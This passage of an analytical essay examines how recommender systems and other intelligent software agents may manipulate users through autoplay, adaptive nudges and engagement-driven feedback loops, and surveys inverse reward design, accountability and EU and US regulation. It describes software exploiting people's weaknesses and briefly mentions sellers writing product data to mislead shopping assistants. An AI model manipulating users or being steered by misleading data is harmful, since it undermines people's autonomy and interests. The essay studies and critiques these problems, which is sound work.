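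Two of these definitions require a deliberate act, which is awkward for programs that learn by trial and error. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* discusses an engineer who never intended Instagram's algorithm to show people far-right propaganda. The algorithm does so partly because people then watch more of these videos than they would have rationally chosen to, and on this view that is enough to make it manipulative. This fits the 2018 account, in which software can find a human weakness without any engineer knowing. Under a definition that requires intention, the company would not be manipulating anyone, at least until somebody there noticed what the software was doing and left it running.

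### Autoplay under four tests

In a footnote, Burr and colleagues list autoplay among the designs worth investigating because it removes the need for an autonomous decision. Suppose a video site turns autoplay on by default. When an episode ends, a ten-second countdown appears, and the next episode starts unless the viewer presses stop. The company keeps the feature because it increases viewing time. One viewer is ironing and wants three episodes in a row. Another meant to go to bed after the first episode but is still watching at one in the morning.

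| Test | Is it manipulation for the viewer who is ironing? | Is it manipulation for the viewer who meant to go to bed? |
|---|---|---|
| Line implied by Burr and colleagues: bypasses reflection and works against the user's interest | No. She gets what she wanted. | Yes. The default carries him past his own decision and leaves him worse off. |
| Susser and colleagues: intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Probably not. The countdown is in plain view. | Probably not, for the same reason. |
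| Klenk: indifference to the person's reasons | Yes, if the company cares only about viewing time. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Ashton and Franklin: deliberate change in preferences that the person has not permitted | No. Her preferences stay the same. | Not after one night. Yes, if the site sets out to make him want late nights that he would rather not want. |

The verdicts differ because the tests use different criteria. For Klenk, only the company's attitude matters, so the answer is the same for both viewers. The line implied by the 2018 paper depends on the outcome for each viewer, so a company could be manipulating one customer and serving another with the same ten-second countdown. Ashton and Franklin are concerned with lasting changes, which the 2018 paper calls second-order effects, so a single bad night doesn't count.

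It is least clear whether the countdown's influence is hidden. The countdown is in plain view, but so is food placed at eye level, which Susser and colleagues call plausibly manipulative because people don't notice its effect on them. Viewers may not notice a countdown's effect either, although most who wondered why they were still watching would quickly think of autoplay. A viewer would find the cause much harder to work out if the site shortened the countdown when its records showed that person was least likely to press stop. That version would be manipulation on this test, and it is also the adaptive kind of nudge that worried Ladyman and his co-authors in 2018.

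For judging software, the line implied in the 2018 paper and Klenk's test seem the most useful, because both can classify a fully visible influence as manipulation. The 2018 line has the advantage of not counting the viewer who is ironing as manipulated. But someone has to decide what is in a viewer's interest, and a site that records only viewing time can't distinguish between the two viewers.

### How strong adaptive nudges are

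These concerns matter more if adaptive nudges are powerful. For evidence that they are, the 2018 paper relies mainly on studies of 3.5 million people online, published by Sandra Matz and colleagues in 2017. The researchers matched persuasive messages, such as advertisements, to people's level of extraversion or openness to experience, two common measures of personality. Matched messages got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Burr and colleagues call this "clear evidence" that the technique, which ISAs could readily use, can "significantly control" what people do.

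"Control" is too strong a word. The percentages are relative, and they are the largest effects the researchers found. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 10,000 people clicked on a mismatched advertisement, a 40% increase would raise that to 140, and the other 9,860 would still not click. Such an increase is valuable to an advertiser and changes many decisions across millions of people, but it gives the advertiser little power over any one person.

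Dean Eckles and co-authors also criticised the design, because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements. Advertising platforms tend to show each advertisement to the people they predict will respond to it. Two advertisements aimed at the same group may therefore reach different people within it, and some of the difference in clicks may come from who saw each one rather than from the match with personality. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Without random assignment, though, the 40% and 50% figures are poor estimates of the effect of matching alone.

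Ladyman and his co-authors note that most companies in 2018 did not use such fine-grained methods and preferred simpler nudges, such as Amazon showing the Kindle version of a book first. The later experiment by Williams and Carroll comes closer to adaptive nudging, though only with simulated users.

Clicks and purchases also don't measure autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue, against Susser and colleagues, that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology leads to a loss of autonomy. An extravert who buys a lipstick after seeing a lively advertisement may be happy with it, even after learning why she saw that version. To find out, researchers would have to tell buyers how the advertisement was chosen for them and ask whether they still stood by the purchase.

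## What the authors propose for research and for protecting users

Burr and colleagues made few firm recommendations in their 2018 paper and left many of their ideas for protecting users as open questions.

Ladyman and his co-authors recommend a shared vocabulary because different kinds of influence need different treatment. A rule against false headlines, for example, would address deception but not a truthful thumbnail that someone can't resist. They also hold that any technology able to steer people's behaviour needs careful analysis and regulation, as medicines, publishing and education do. British law protects many online purchases but exempts some, such as package holidays and travel tickets, which a well-timed nudge could lead someone to buy on impulse.

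Ladyman and his co-authors want research to prioritise nudges that adapt to the individual, feedback loops that favour the most compelling offers, and behavioural addiction. They want particular attention paid to designs that encourage heavy use by children and people prone to addiction. They say remedies may include new technology, business models and laws, and possibly education, but they do not choose between them.

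### Stated goals or revealed weaknesses

One open question is whether ISAs should have to respect users' stated goals over their "revealed weaknesses". The wording suggests that they should, but the authors do not argue for this. A stated goal can be out of date or too vague to act on.

Milli and colleagues tested the idea in their Twitter study by re-ranking tweets according to what participants said they wanted to see. The tweets ranked this way contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but the re-ranking also risked reinforcing echo chambers. Following people's stated wishes may therefore reduce one harm that worried Burr and colleagues but worsen another.

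The authors also ask whether it would be coercion for a company to promote a "healthier diet" of news over clickbait. By their definition, it would be coercion only if the company removed the clickbait or attached conditions to reading it. Moving better articles up the list would be a nudge. They also consider whether software should make different recommendations to people who seem addicted or increasingly polarised. This would require diagnosing them from their clicks, and the authors doubt that clicks can support such conclusions.

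### Inverse reward design

The value alignment problem is how to make a system pursue what matters to the people it affects. Burr and colleagues discuss one proposed technical solution, inverse reward design, from a group that includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell.

An ordinary learning program takes the reward its designer wrote as its whole goal. With inverse reward design, the program treats that reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer really wanted. It works in three steps:

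1. The program considers many possible "true" rewards.
2. It gives more weight to those that would make the written reward a sensible choice for the setting in which the designer developed it.
3. In a new setting, where the remaining candidates may disagree, it avoids actions that some of them rate as very bad.

In an invented example, a video site rewards its software for clicks and develops it using daytime viewers, for whom clicks are a good guide to the true reward. Two possible true rewards fit this evidence equally well: clicks are good at any hour, or they are good by day but make the viewer lose sleep at night. When the software first serves a viewer at one in the morning, it gives each possibility a 50% chance.

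| Action | Value if clicks are good at any hour | Value if late clicks cost sleep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a thriller | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Suggest stopping for the night | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Software that took the written reward literally would start the thriller. Software that is unsure about the reward suggests stopping.

The method assumes that the reward the designer wrote worked well where the designer tried it. If the daytime viewers were already clicking on things they regretted, the method would not make the software cautious. The method also tries to infer what the designer wanted. If the company wanted viewing time, software that inferred this perfectly would still ignore the viewer's sleep.

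Burr and colleagues describe the method slightly differently, as software that estimates the user's reward function by observing the user. That is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, a related technique that infers goals from behaviour. Their main objection, which applies to this version, is that behaviour does not show whether a choice was habitual or deliberate, so the software cannot determine which kind of choice to align with. They doubt that uncertainty would be enough to solve this. It may stop the software from acting rashly, but more clicks of the same kind would not resolve the uncertainty.

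Their other objection concerns a ride-sharing app, where the software deals with both a driver who wants a high fare and a passenger who wants a low one. The authors conclude that Russell's approach "would not work" here, because the software has to favour one at the other's expense.

This seems to be a separate problem about weighing interests, not a flaw in the method. Suppose the driver would accept any fare above £8 and the passenger would pay up to £14. Any fare in between leaves both better off than no ride, but they still disagree about how to divide the £6. Software with both exact figures would still have to choose how to divide it, as would a human dispatcher. The example does show that "align the software with the user" is an incomplete instruction when there are several users. The same problem arises with a news feed, which also affects the people who post and the advertisers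 who pay.

### Adding negative feedback

If self-reinforcing loops cause the harm, one remedy is to add negative feedback, which damps them. A one-sided news feed could occasionally include other opinions. For people at risk of addiction, the software could offer smaller rewards or limit how much they use it. The authors think these ideas sound sensible but have three worries about them.

They worry that such measures may be paternalistic, which was Keeling's objection to nudges towards opposing views. This objection is weaker when users choose the measure, as most people did when Allcott and colleagues offered them optional time limits.

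Users may also not want negative feedback, or it may backfire. Some minority groups have benefited from filter bubbles, where they could discuss matters important to their identity without being attacked. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting people's political beliefs can make them hold those beliefs more firmly. The 2018 paper notes that researchers disagreed about how common this effect was.

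The evidence now suggests that backfire is rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, whom the 2018 paper cites as sceptics, tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none. Correcting a false belief is different from varying a whole feed, which Nyhan and other researchers tested with Meta in 2020. For three months, they cut what about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and found no measurable increase or decrease in polarisation. Backfire is therefore a poor reason to reject more varied feeds, but variety alone may not do much good.

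Reducing hostility looks somewhat more promising. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors reported an experiment with about 1,250 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For some of them, a browser extension moved posts hostile to political opponents further down the feed. After ten days, these people felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect is small and was measured over a short period, but the researchers achieved it without help from X.

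Burr and colleagues think change may require regulation or a different source of revenue, because less effective software may earn a company less. They add that regulators cannot avoid the value alignment problem. If a law stopped companies from maximising clicks, regulators would still have to decide what companies should maximise instead, and whether the wellbeing of society should come before that of the individual user.

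### Who should answer for the harm

Someone also has to be accountable when software undermines a person's autonomy. The 2018 paper describes the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders' argument that software can be a moral agent. In their account, an agent interacts with its environment, can change its own state, and can adapt the rules for doing so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. A recommender system meets all these conditions.

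Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. Software does not deserve reward or punishment, so it is not morally responsible. But it can be accountable, meaning that people can censure it by modifying, removing or deleting it.

Burr and colleagues raise several objections to this view. Arguably, a moral agent must also be morally responsible. The conditions also seem to cover many animals, which people do not normally regard as moral agents. Many philosophers think that only something whose own interests matter morally can be a moral agent, and it is not very plausible that current ISAs have such interests. Someone could accept that a machine might one day be a moral agent and still deny that current ISAs are.

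Ladyman and his co-authors conclude that if restricting someone's autonomy is a morally relevant action, then "an ISA or its designers" should be accountable for it and face some suitable form of censure. They regard an ISA as only partly responsible for changes in behaviour, because it exploits weaknesses that people already have.

Deleting a recommender system would achieve little if the company could train another one with the same reward the next day. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that the public might struggle to accept censure of an intelligent software agent without any penalty for the company that runs it. They also suggest asking whether a fault was foreseeable before the company deployed the software. This test is more useful because it applies even when no engineer intended the harm.

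In their 2021 paper with Teresa Scantamburlo, Cristianini and Ladyman described a platform and its users as a single "social machine", with people among its working parts. Their simplest example is an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score points by typing the same word. The players only want to win, but together they produce accurate labels for a huge collection of images. Similarly, people on a video site choose something to watch, and the system learns from their choices how to keep other people watching.

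On this account, such a system can pursue a goal that none of its users has, and its behaviour emerges from all its parts together, as in an ant colony. Its designers may not be able to control it either. Engineers can design rules that produce a chosen result in a few cases, such as auctions, but no general method exists. The three authors ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to stop false news on a system it cannot control, and whether it is reasonable to let such a system operate at all. They leave open whether responsibility lies with the users, the designers or the system itself.

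A company is still responsible for its recommender even if it can't predict which video will spread, because it chooses the reward and the layout and can switch features off. The experiments on X also show that changing the ranking changes what people see and do. The company's position is similar to that of a dog owner, who can be liable for a bite without controlling the dog's every movement.

### What European and American law now requires

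The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) works in roughly this way. It makes very large platforms assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user.

In February 2026 the European Commission applied these rules to features that the 2018 paper had discussed. In its preliminary view of TikTok, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said can put users into "autopilot mode". It also thought that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long children spend on it at night, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson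 called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The breaks are the kind of negative feedback that Burr and colleagues described. The last demand goes further because it concerns the reward itself, but the Commission does not say in its announcement what should replace engagement.

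The Commission addressed feedback loops in November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, and the Commission thinks this can harm the mental health of children and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

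All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms its view of Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The legal argument is open to challenge. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, noted that the February press release did not name the articles of the DSA that TikTok had supposedly broken. On the same site, *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and treated them as largely strategic and symbolic.

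The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm. The threshold of significant harm probably excludes most of the nudges in the 2018 paper. A viewer who loses an hour's sleep to autoplay would be unlikely to have a case, even if it happened to millions of others.

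The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, may fill part of this gap with new rules on manipulative and addictive design. The proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but think parts of the text need clarifying or improving.

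The proposal would give users an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act*. This respects autonomy better than a ban, because people who like autoplay can keep it. But if the feature starts switched on, the people who most need the switch, those who have trouble stopping, have to find it and use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues more broadly that the plans still leave too much of the work to users. If Meta switched features off by default, as the Commission demands, the people who want them would have to turn them back on.

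In the United States, much of the legislation has come from the states and concerns children. In 2024, New York and California both passed laws that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents, but neither law protects adults.

### When users can say what they want

Burr and colleagues assumed that people could not talk to ISAs, which therefore had to learn from clicks. People can now tell an AI assistant what they want and why, and the assistant can ask questions when it is unsure. This weakens the authors' main objection to inverse reward design, because the software no longer has to rely on behaviour alone.

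*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) considers assistants that run on the user's side and deal with shopping sites for them. A user might ask for the laptop with the longest battery life under $1,000. The assistant can compare offers from several shops, and countdown timers and attractive layouts should have much less effect on it than on a person. The shop would have to rely more on what the 2018 paper calls trading and less on nudging.

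But a user's stated goal is also a proxy for what they want. In Sun's example, a user asks for "a reliable laptop for work", and the assistant buys the cheapest one with decent reviews, ignoring the user's unstated preferences about weight, looks and brand. Sun thinks assistants will need to ask questions before they act, and adds that many people don't know exactly what they want. Sellers may also write product data to mislead assistants. And whether an assistant can be trusted depends on the reward it is trained on, as the experiment by Williams and Carroll showed.

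Sun expects assistants to matter most for purchases, where people care about the result. An assistant can filter or schedule videos, but it can't watch them for someone. People will therefore still deal directly with the feeds that most concerned Burr and colleagues. Someone could ask an assistant at 6 p.m. to stop the videos at 11, and then tell it at 11 to carry on. Both instructions are clear, and the assistant has to choose between them. It would have better grounds for stopping the videos if the person had also told it at 6 to ignore any later change of mind.
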